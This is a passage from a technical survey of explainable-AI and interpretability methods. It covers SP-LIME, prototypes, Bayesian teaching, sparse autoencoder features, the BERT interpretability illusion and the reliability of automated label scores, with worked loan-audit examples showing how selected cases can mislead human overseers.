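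People chose correctly 53% of the time when the explanation was a video of what the agent had done from a similar position during training, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With a forecast of the agent's rewards, they chose correctly 35% of the time, largely because negative rewards helped them recognize the agent that was trying to lose. With a description of the next action (29%) or a saliency map (23%), they did about as well as guessing. The poor result for the saliency map agrees with Huber and colleagues' findings.

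People were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation were unrelated to their accuracy. More confident answers were more often right with the video but more often wrong with the description of the next action.

Results for teams of agents are modest so far. In a study of 20 people, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that a new way of summarizing a team's behaviour was rated slightly more complete than a baseline, but the other quality ratings did not differ significantly.

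In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) replaced the film of highlights with a written summary. Their software describes each step of an agent's behaviour in words, and a language model condenses the descriptions into a summary of the agent's strategy. They compared summaries based on 50 episodes with films of 20 diverse highlights. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door, and the analysis included 192 people.

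Most participants (75.5%) preferred the written summary. But when they had to match a summary to one of three short videos, accuracy did not differ significantly between text and film summaries. For one of the three agents, readers of the text were significantly more confident.

A written summary can draw on every recorded episode, so readers don't have to judge an agent from a few clips. However, the language model now selects what to mention, and it can make mistakes. Admoni and colleagues had graduate students with relevant experience check the summaries, which scored 84% for precision when partly correct claims counted as half. The students all rejected a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls. Readers would need to go back to the recordings to discover that error, whereas a clip at least shows what the agent did.

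## Algorithms that choose which cases to show

Programs that make highlight films pick critical states, the moments when a lot depends on the agent's next action. A loan model makes separate decisions, so an algorithm that picks cases for an auditor needs another way to select them. Some algorithms choose cases to reveal as many of the model's reasons as possible, and others to represent the data well or to teach the viewer something specific.

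### SP-LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues call their algorithm SP-LIME, where SP stands for "submodular pick". It uses LIME to explain every available case, then chooses as many cases as the person has time to read.

The algorithm first builds a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature, such as a word. Each entry, W_ij, is the size of the weight that feature j has in the explanation of case i, ignoring its direction. A feature's importance is the square root of its column total:

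I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large table. SP-LIME adds one case at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. This greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with the same number of cases. The guarantee holds because the coverage a case would add never increases as other cases join the set.

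Here is a small table in which every weight is 1 or 0.

| Case | Word a | Word b | Word c | Word d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Importance** | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Case 1 and its twin, case 2, would each add 3.15 to coverage. Case 3 would add 2.73, and cases 4 and 5 would add 1.41 each. The algorithm takes case 1 first. Case 2 would now add nothing, and case 3 would add only 1.00, because the set already covers word b. Case 4 would still add 1.41, so the algorithm takes it, then stops because the budget is two cases. No other pair has higher coverage, but the person never sees word c.

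If c is the applicant's postcode, the auditor has missed the reason she most needed to see. The square root makes this less likely, since a reason that appears in 400 cases counts only ten times as much as one that appears in four. But when the algorithm can show only a few cases, it still leaves out a rare reason first, unless that reason shares a case with common reasons that the set doesn't yet cover.

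SP-LIME also ignores whether the model's outputs are correct and, once the selected cases include a reason, how often that reason occurs. Suppose each explanation of a loan decision gives a single reason, always with the same weight.

| Reason | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 500 | 90% |
| Debts | 300 | 80% |
| Missed payments | 150 | 60% |
| Gap in employment | 40 | 50% |
| Postcode | 10 | 0% |

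The model is right 80% of the time. With a budget of four, SP-LIME shows one decision for each of the first four reasons. If it breaks ties at random, 70% of these will be correct on average. With a budget of five, it adds a postcode case and the figure falls to 56%, so the larger sample gives a worse idea of the model's accuracy. An auditor who knew how many decisions each reason accounted for could weight the four cases accordingly. Her estimate would average 81%, but it would typically be off by about 20 points, no better than an estimate from four random cases. Real explanations overlap, so there are fewer ties and most cases have no chance of appearing, and weighting can't correct for that.

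### How SP-LIME performed in tests

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested SP-LIME on simulated users, who had to choose between two classifiers of product reviews. The researchers added ten artificial features that correlated with the answer in the training and validation data but not in the test data. The two classifiers were about equally accurate on the validation data, but one was at least five points more accurate on the test data. A simulated user distrusted every artificial feature it saw in the explanations and chose the classifier that depended less on those features. Across 800 runs, these users chose correctly more often with SP-LIME's cases than with random ones, especially when they saw only a few. This result was almost inevitable, because the users recognised a bad feature as soon as it appeared, and SP-LIME tries to choose cases that show as many important features as possible.

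The human tests are better evidence. People compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" with a version trained without many such words. The original was more accurate on newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Each condition had 100 people, who each read six documents with explanations from both classifiers. They were much better at choosing the classifier that would work on the web pages when SP-LIME picked the documents than when the documents were random.

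In another experiment, people marked words that the classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, people had removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME chose the cases and 157 when the cases were random. The classifiers from the SP-LIME group were also more accurate on the web pages.

The paper also contains a well-known experiment with huskies and wolves, which did not use SP-LIME because the researchers had not worked out how to apply it to images. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, one labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and one labelled a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as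 something it might be using. After seeing explanations of the same ten images, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The explanations probably helped a great deal, but the choice of images may have helped too. Both errors suggested that the classifier was relying on snow. If only 2% of photographs were exceptions to the link between wolves and snow, ten random ones would include at least one exception only 18% of the time. All the students had also taken a machine-learning course, and no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations.

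Researchers still use SP-LIME's selection rule. *L2GTX* (2026) applies it to explanations of time series, with clusters in place of words. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines coverage differently. It treats each local explanation as a small model of the system and looks for a few that together explain as many cases as possible to a set standard. If five explanations cover 90% of cases, the overseer knows that they don't meet that standard for the other 10%. Unlike SP-LIME's coverage, this figure describes the whole dataset, but it measures how well the explanations match the system, not how often the system is right.

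### Prototypes and criticisms

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) present MMD-critic, an algorithm that chooses cases without using explanations. They argue that typical examples, or prototypes, rarely give an adequate picture of complex data, so the algorithm also selects *criticisms*, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

MMD-critic needs a measure of how similar any two cases are. It greedily picks prototypes whose mix resembles that of the data, and then gives every remaining case a score:

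f(x) = average similarity of x to all the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

The criticisms are the cases whose scores are furthest from zero, with a bonus for differing from each other. Suppose 20 people apply for loans, nine of them salaried, nine self-employed and two students, and similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The best two prototypes are one salaried and one self-employed applicant. Each remaining salaried or self-employed applicant scores 9/20 − 1/2 = −0.05, while a student scores 2/20 − 0 = 0.10 and becomes the criticism. A single student among 1,000 applicants would score only 0.001, so the method is better at finding neglected groups than one-off cases.

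If the loan model is right for 90% of salaried applicants, 80% of the self-employed and 20% of students, its overall accuracy is about 79%. Averaging the rates for the two groups with prototypes gives 85%, because this leaves out the students. Adding a student as a criticism lowers the average to 63%. Prototypes can give a reasonable estimate of accuracy if there are enough of them and the model tends to get similar cases all right or all wrong, but criticisms overrepresent small groups by design.

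The similarity measure compares inputs, so MMD-critic summarises the data and not the model. It would show the auditor that some applicants are students, but she would still have to find out how the model treats them. In slides about the method, Kim and colleagues leave evaluating models with model-dependent similarity measures to future work.

In a small pilot study of the method, participants saw images from six related groups, such as kinds of fox, and had to decide which group a new image belonged to.

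| Images shown from each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random sample | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Carefully chosen images seem to have helped participants more than the full set did. But only four people took part, a weakness that Jitkrittum (2017) raises in journal-club slides on the paper. The advantage of adding criticisms could easily be due to chance.

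*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) later found no advantage in showing people MMD-critic's criticisms as well as its prototypes. People scored 50.6 with both and 53.2 with the prototypes alone. They did better with examples chosen by how easily the model changes its answer. This rule's prototypes are images that the model still classifies correctly after ten rounds of small changes designed to mislead it, and its criticisms are images that the model gets wrong after one round.

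### Bayesian teaching

The earlier model of a teacher who chooses examples for a pupil can also be used to select which cases to show. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes this approach, called Bayesian teaching, in which an algorithm replaces the teacher and a model of how the person learns replaces the pupil.

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested the rule on 631 people. Participants saw an image and guessed which of two labels a classifier had given it. In one trial, the classifier had mistaken a barn for a flagpole. Some participants also saw two example images for each label, and some saw saliency maps.

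The modelled learner was itself a neural network. It predicted the classifier's choice with probability u/(u + v), where u measures how well the new image matches the examples for the label the classifier chose, and v measures how well it matches the examples for the other label. If u is 0.6 and v is 0.1, the probability is 0.86. To explain the barn, the method would look for photographs of flagpoles that resemble this barn and photographs of barns that don't. The researchers called a set of examples helpful if the probability was above 0.8. They chose their "random" sets to spread the probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, rather than drawing them at random, so many sets were certain to be misleading.

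People who saw helpful examples and saliency maps correctly predicted the classifier's label 55.0% of the time, compared with 49.8% for those who saw neither. People without explanations mostly assumed the classifier would agree with them. They correctly predicted its label 85% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations, these figures were 79% and 44%.

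The saliency maps seem to have produced the improvement on wrong answers. Helpful examples did better than "random" ones when the classifier was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Overall, people who saw examples did no better than those who saw none.

The choice of test images also affects the main result. The researchers included 100 images that the classifier got wrong and 50 that it got right. If people's accuracy on each kind of image stayed the same for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, they would correctly predict about 80% of its answers without explanations and about 75% with them. Explanations would lower people's overall accuracy for any classifier that was right more than about 64% of the time. They might still be worthwhile for an overseer whose main job is to catch errors.

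Bayesian teaching can mislead people if the belief it is used to teach is false. In this experiment, the belief concerned one image at a time, so the examples gave no information about the classifier's overall accuracy. A teacher could try to convey that a loan model is right 80% of the time, perhaps by showing eight correct decisions and two errors. The same method could teach that the model is always right by showing ten correct decisions. The teacher has to know the model's actual accuracy beforehand, and an auditor who sees only the examples can't check it.

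### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Training people to use a model is another reason to choose cases carefully. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked 480 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which their model was 86% accurate. Some people first studied ten reviews with the words most important to the model highlighted. The researchers chose these reviews at random, with SP-LIME, or with a new rule that rewards showing important words twice, at least three reviews apart. Other participants read guidelines, with or without examples, or had no training. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help from the model.

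Accuracy was around 60% after every kind of training, and SP-LIME's examples were no better than random ones. Only random examples and guidelines on their own were significantly better than no training.

SP-LIME may have done better in the newsgroup tests because people there only had to notice that the model relied on an irrelevant word, such as "Posting". In the hotel reviews, "Chicago" was a sign of a fake because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. That connection is harder to work out from a highlighted word. In a smaller interview study, all 12 people who saw selected examples were confused about why the model had linked certain words to fake or genuine reviews.

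The ten examples also couldn't teach people when the model fails. Lai and colleagues note that the model happened to classify all ten correctly, because they came from its training data, on which it was even more accurate.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm that chooses examples to teach people when to let an AI answer for them. It assumes that a person already has a habit of when to rely on the AI, and changes it only for cases similar to the examples. The algorithm repeatedly adds the example that would most improve the joint performance of the person and the AI. An auditor who already checks every applicant with a recent bankruptcy would therefore see no examples of that kind. If all the cases near each example call for the same choice about whether to rely on the AI, the algorithm achieves at least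 63% of the greatest possible improvement, for the same mathematical reason as SP-LIME.

The algorithm works much better if it has information about the person's mistakes. In one simulation with 30 examples, the learner's accuracy was 6.4 points below the best possible when the algorithm had full information and 13.5 points below when it had no information about where the learner went wrong. Without any teaching, the gap was 16.7 points.

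The researchers then tested the method on 150 crowd workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages or left them to a simulated AI. The AI was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group studied nine examples chosen by the algorithm, and another studied 18 chosen with LIME. A third group had no training but could see the AI's answers during the test. Scores out of 100 measure how closely an answer matched the correct wording.

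| | Algorithm's examples | LIME's examples | No training, AI's answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| People who learned the right lesson | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | – |

Half of the people who saw the algorithm's examples learned which topics the AI was good and bad at, and they scored about nine points higher than the rest of their group. People in the algorithm's group also saw contrasting examples and a list of words typical of each topic, so the comparison with LIME doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The pattern they had to learn was also unusually simple. The AI was always right on music and always wrong on football, and few real systems differ that much between topics.

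Each of the nine examples came from a different topic, regardless of how many questions the topic contained, and two topics had no example. The AI's share of correct answers among the nine therefore did not indicate its overall accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues warn that someone could fabricate an AI's predictions and use their method to make workers rely on it, but they believe the method can give an unbiased overview if the data is genuine. However, a vendor could mislead people even with genuine cases by setting the algorithm to maximise reliance instead of joint performance.

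Researchers can also choose examples from earlier learners' mistakes. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) looks for test questions about a robot's behaviour where most of the people who answered wrongly gave the same answer. It then uses that answer as an example of what the robot would not do. These examples correct common misunderstandings, but they do not show how often the robot fails.

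### Teaching patterns of failure

A written rule can cover more cases than a single example. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) use an algorithm to find groups of similar cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in words, and people learn the descriptions before they start work. The training improved accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in noisy images with an AI, but had no effect when they answered exam-style questions with a language model. In both tasks, the researchers also told people how well humans and the AI performed, so they didn't have to infer this from the examples.

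Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the training failed with the language model. One possible reason is that the rules were poor. When they tested automatic methods on failure patterns they already knew, a method that prompted a language model came close to finding them, but the algorithm from the 2023 study did not. Another is that the study measured the wrong thing, since someone may correctly decide not to trust the model on a question and still be unable to answer it. In a new experiment, teaching people the patterns made them better at predicting when the model would fail, even though it didn't make their final answers more accurate.

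Stringham and colleagues also propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern

The loan model made 1,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong. It made 300 decisions with low confidence, of which 120 were wrong and 180 were right. The pattern "low confidence" has a coverage of 120/200, or 60%, and an error ratio of 120/180, or 0.67, so 40% of the low-confidence decisions were wrong. An auditor who also knows that the pattern fits 30% of all decisions can calculate the overall error rate as 0.30 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 20%. She can't do this with the other methods' examples alone, because the figures she needs come from all 1,000 decisions.

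Even a good pattern may cover few of a model's errors. The researchers looked for mathematical skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo they found five, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model that is also old now, they found only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A person who learned that pattern perfectly would have no warning of the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

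## Top-activating examples in interpretability research

SP-LIME and Bayesian teaching choose cases that explain a model's outputs. Researchers who study a model's internal parts usually use a simpler method and look at the inputs that make a part respond most strongly.

### Neurons, features and labels

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one list per layer. A neuron is one position in a list, and its activation is the number there for a given input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons.

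A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions. It learns to rewrite the larger model's activity, x, as a sum of a few features out of many:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each z, which is never negative, is that feature's activation for the current input. A standard version of the training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

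The first term penalizes inaccurate rewriting. The second penalizes feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They rewrote the 2,304 numbers in one layer using 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

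Researchers can't study every response of 73,728 features, so they usually run a dataset through the model, sort the inputs by a feature's activation, read the top ten or twenty, and label the feature with their guess about what those inputs have in common. Language models now do much of this reading. For example, Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 top-activating passages for each feature and asked it for a short description.

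### When the top ten mislead

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read applicants' letters. A researcher runs 10,000 sentences through it and finds a feature for which the ten sentences that activate it most strongly all mention a missed payment, so she labels it "missed payments". The feature actually responds to apologies, and the most abject apologies in her sample are about missed payments.

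| Feature's activation | Sentences | Mention a missed payment | Contain an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the top ten) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 190 | 30 | 180 |
| 0 | 9,800 | 160 | 10 |

Her label fits all of the top ten responses but only 30 of the 190 weaker ones, which are mostly apologies for things like late paperwork. It also fits 160 sentences that don't activate the feature, where the applicant mentions a missed payment but doesn't apologize. An auditor who used the feature to find missed payments would overlook four out of five. The label "apologies" is much better, but she has no reason to prefer it based on the top ten.

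People who study top examples have trouble predicting a unit's weaker responses. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed crowd workers images that activated a unit of an image model very strongly or very weakly, then asked them which of two new images activated it more. The workers were right about 80% of the time when the new images were also among the most extreme in the dataset. The researchers repeated the test on two of the nine models with less extreme images, and accuracy fell sharply even when these came from the 99th percentile of activations. When the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit, testing workers on images from the 99th percentile reduced accuracy almost to guessing.

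Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top to suggest that strong and moderate activations reflected different behaviours. Such a difference could have made the drop an unfair result. They also could not easily predict which units people would still understand in the harder test, since units that people understood well from extreme images often became confusing with milder ones.

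Top examples can also hide a gap in a feature's responses. One cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named and described in 2024 and Korznikov and colleagues list among the known defects of sparse autoencoders. Suppose one direction stands for financial trouble and another, at right angles to it, for bankruptcy. A sentence about bankruptcy involves both. An autoencoder could represent it with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. Or it could use a single "bankruptcy" feature that points halfway between the two directions. If all directions have the same length, this feature needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, to produce the same result. The penalty on activity therefore favours the single feature, and training leaves the "financial trouble" feature at zero when the sentence is about bankruptcy.

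The top examples for the "financial trouble" feature would still be about debts and missed payments, so the label would look right. But an auditor who used the feature as an alarm would get no warning about the bankrupt applicants, and looking at more top examples wouldn't help because the feature wouldn't activate on those applicants.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The dataset also matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues sorted 624,712 sentences from four sources by how strongly they activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking a document, a business card or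 a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have given the neuron a clear label, with no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset each set came from but not how the sentences had been chosen. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences.

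| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Sentences that fitted it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Score along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.9 |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 5.1 |

The patterns in the top sentences were real, since random sentences seldom produced them. But they appeared as often for random directions as for neurons, so finding one was no evidence that the neuron was special. Each neuron also had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, so its label changed with the data.

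Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so changing the dataset changes which neighbours lie at the far end. The researchers still allow that neurons can be meaningful. On the Quora questions, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased, a trend across the whole range that the top ten sentences alone couldn't establish. They recommend testing every label on several datasets.

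### Scoring labels automatically

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to score labels without human raters. One language model writes a label for a neuron, a second uses the label to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word or word fragment in a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This method, called simulation, tests a label on text it wasn't based on. Bills and colleagues used a mixture of top-activating and random passages.

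Mixing top-activating sentences with random ones makes the test easier than it looks. In the letters example, a random sentence has only a 2% chance of activating the feature, so a researcher will usually learn from ten random sentences only that the feature is inactive most of the time. If the researcher uses a label to predict which of the top ten sentences and ten random ones activate the feature, both labels will look excellent, since "missed payments" will be right for about 98% of the sentences and "apologies" for 99.9%.

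*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts 18 such measures into one mathematical framework and proposes two sanity checks. One removes correct marks showing where the labelled concept occurs, and the other adds wrong marks. A sound score should fall in both cases. Several common evaluations fail, including those that use only top-activating inputs and those that use top and random ones. Added marks are easily missed. If someone wrongly marked another 200 inactive sentences as apologies, none would be in the top ten, and a random sample of ten would contain one only about a fifth of the time.

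EleutherAI, a research organization, uses a wider sample in a test called detection. A language model reads a feature's label and predicts which passages activate the feature. The passages include activating ones from every tenth of the activation range and twenty random ones that don't activate the feature. This test would expose the problem with the label "missed payments" among the weaker responses. It would be less likely to expose sentences about missed payments that don't activate the feature, because twenty random inactive sentences would include at least one of these only 28% of the time.

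A low score can also reflect either a poor label or a feature that is hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that these methods make it hard to tell which. A feature that responds consistently to apologies might score badly just because its label is wrong.

### Rating labels over the whole range

Human evaluations have usually had the same weakness as top-only scores. Crowd workers see a neuron's top-activating inputs and rate how well a label describes them. As Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, this measures only recall. If we treat a label as a prediction of which inputs activate the neuron, then

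recall = active inputs that fit the label / all active inputs

precision = active inputs that fit the label / all inputs that fit the label

Raters who see only top inputs measure recall on only the strongest responses. The label "missed payments" has a recall of 100% on the top ten sentences but 20% on all 200 active ones. Its precision is also 20%, but the raters can't discover this because they never see inactive sentences. An empty label like "sentences" would have perfect recall on any sample.

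Oikarinen and colleagues instead score a label by its correlation with the neuron's activation. For input i, let aᵢ be the activation and cᵢ be 1 if the input fits the label and 0 if it doesn't. Subtract the average from each and divide by its standard deviation to get Aᵢ and Cᵢ. The score is then

ρ = average of AᵢCᵢ over all inputs

The score is high only if the inputs that fit the label have high activations and the others have low ones. In the letters example, "missed payments" scores 0.23 and "apologies" scores 0.91.

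Finding out which inputs fit a label is expensive. The study looked at image models and used a dataset of 50,000 images. Checking one label on every image would cost $600, at $0.004 per rating and three raters per image. Rating a small random sample is cheaper, but most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, a random sample of 90 images will contain no example of it 91% of the time.

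The researchers use importance sampling, which deliberately picks the more informative images and then corrects for having done so. If qᵢ is the chance of drawing image i and pᵢ is its chance under uniform sampling, the best choice is

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ|AᵢCᵢ|

and the estimate from n drawn images is

ρ ≈ (1/n) × sum of (pᵢ/qᵢ)AᵢCᵢ

An image that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts for a fiftieth as much, so overrepresenting strong activations doesn't inflate the score. The formula for q requires Cᵢ, which the raters are supposed to provide, so the researchers use an estimate from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They also give every image some chance of being drawn, in case SigLIP's estimate is wrong.

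Raters make mistakes too, which matter most for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and raters are wrong 13% of the time. If two raters both say an image contains the concept, a majority vote counts it as present. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that it is present is only 31%, because so many images without the concept could produce two false alarms. Oikarinen and colleagues use this probability instead of a vote, and use SigLIP to get a better starting estimate for each image.

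In the first version of the study, importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer labelled images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy, and a better method of combining ratings cut the cost by another factor of five. Together they reduced the estimated cost of evaluating 1,000 labels from $108,000 to $720. The published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), reported smaller savings after a larger validation study in which raters made more mistakes.

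| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from choosing images | About 30-fold | About 13-fold |
| Saving from combining ratings | About 5-fold | About 3-fold |
| Total saving | About 150-fold | About 40-fold |
| Estimated cost of 1,000 labels | $108,000 reduced to $720 | $90,000 reduced to $2,160 |
| Raters' error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Ratings per label | 90 images, 2 raters each | 180 images, 3 raters each |
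| Typical error in the correlation | 12% | 20% |

The saving depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports a simulation with 180 images in which importance sampling cut the average error from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. Where SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error was 27% with either method. Researchers who study an unfamiliar concept may therefore gain little. They can also sample by activation alone, which works less well overall than sampling with SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling.

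The researchers used these tools to compare five ways of labelling neurons in two image models. Linear Explanations, the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations, did best, but its average correlation was only 0.21. The others ranged from 0.10 to 0.15. Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they relied mainly on top-activating inputs and produced labels that were too specific.

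Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than it appears from its average, because the method used SigLIP to create its labels and the researchers also used SigLIP to help interpret the ratings. When they combined the ratings without SigLIP's estimates, the method averaged 0.11 and the runner-up 0.10, a difference that could be due to chance. All five scores stayed low. The study covered only late layers of image models, and Oikarinen and colleagues think top inputs may describe sparse autoencoder features better than they describe ordinary neurons.

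### How the draw changes the score

Automatic scores for autoencoder features depend heavily on which passages the software picks. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored about 250 features at a time from two language models, changing one part of the procedure while keeping the rest fixed. Besides simulation and detection, they used fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage are the right ones, and purity, which measures whether the highest activations belong only to the labelled concept.

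They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. Around 0, a feature's score under one procedure says nothing about its score under another, and estimates can come out slightly negative. These are the results for Pythia-160M, a small open language model:

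| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a label barely changed simulation and detection scores, but a new draw from the same dataset changed them almost completely. Detection scores had a reliability of 0.18 across draws, so a feature that scores 0.20 above average on one draw should score about 0.04 above average on the next. For simulation, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%.

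A changed score on a new dataset isn't necessarily an error, since a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two datasets of general web text, where specialization is a less likely explanation. The labels remained similar in meaning even when the scores changed considerably, so comparing labels would not have revealed the instability.

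For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict, which is an average of 0.4 shared features for two random sets of ten out of 250. A researcher who displays her ten highest-scoring features may therefore be showing features that scored well by luck, even before anyone decides which finished studies to publish.

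Van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that researchers who used one dataset and one draw can't safely attribute differences in scores to the type of autoencoder. The evidence for this is weaker, because such comparisons average over many features, which cancels out much of the luck in individual scores. Average detection scores ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four datasets. Average simulation scores varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705, so the choice of dataset could still hide a modest difference between autoencoder types. The study also compared only three types of autoencoder, which may understate how much the type can matter.

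### Random networks and random features

A stable score could still be misleading if features from a model that had learned nothing received it too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, which left the models unable to predict text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the random models and the originals, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Finally, they labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels.

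The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in smaller ones. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so the input differed each time a word appeared. Labels for this version scored close to chance, which shows that the test could detect a complete lack of structure. The main measure was fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues later found unreliable under every change they made. This unreliability could make trained and random models harder to tell apart, but it wouldn't explain why random models scored so far above the control.

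Features that respond to a single word can explain the high scores. A random network still receives the same numbers each time the word "loan" appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to "loan". Its top examples will be consistent and its label easy to check, although the network has learned nothing about loans. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models, features stayed tied to one or a few words. The label scores didn't measure this difference.

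Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They labelled 200 features from each version and tested each label on 50 passages that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90, and a version whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting points scored 0.87. The constrained version also scored about the same as the fully trained one (0.73 against 0.72) when the researchers edited features to change one of the model's facts without disturbing others, such as changing the country of Paris to Japan while keeping its language as French.

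Those figures make random features look better than they are. "Near" meant a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so training could still give a feature a cosine of up to 0.6 with another direction. That is far above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so these features could learn a great deal. Training could also change the part of the autoencoder that determines when a feature is active, and top examples and labels depend entirely on that part.

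When the researchers fixed that part at random, so that training could adjust only each feature's threshold and direction, the results were clearly worse. The score for editing facts fell to 0.63, and only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. But if the 200 tested features were typical, an autoencoder with 73,728 features would still contain about 22,000 with labels above that score, easily enough to supply a paper's examples.

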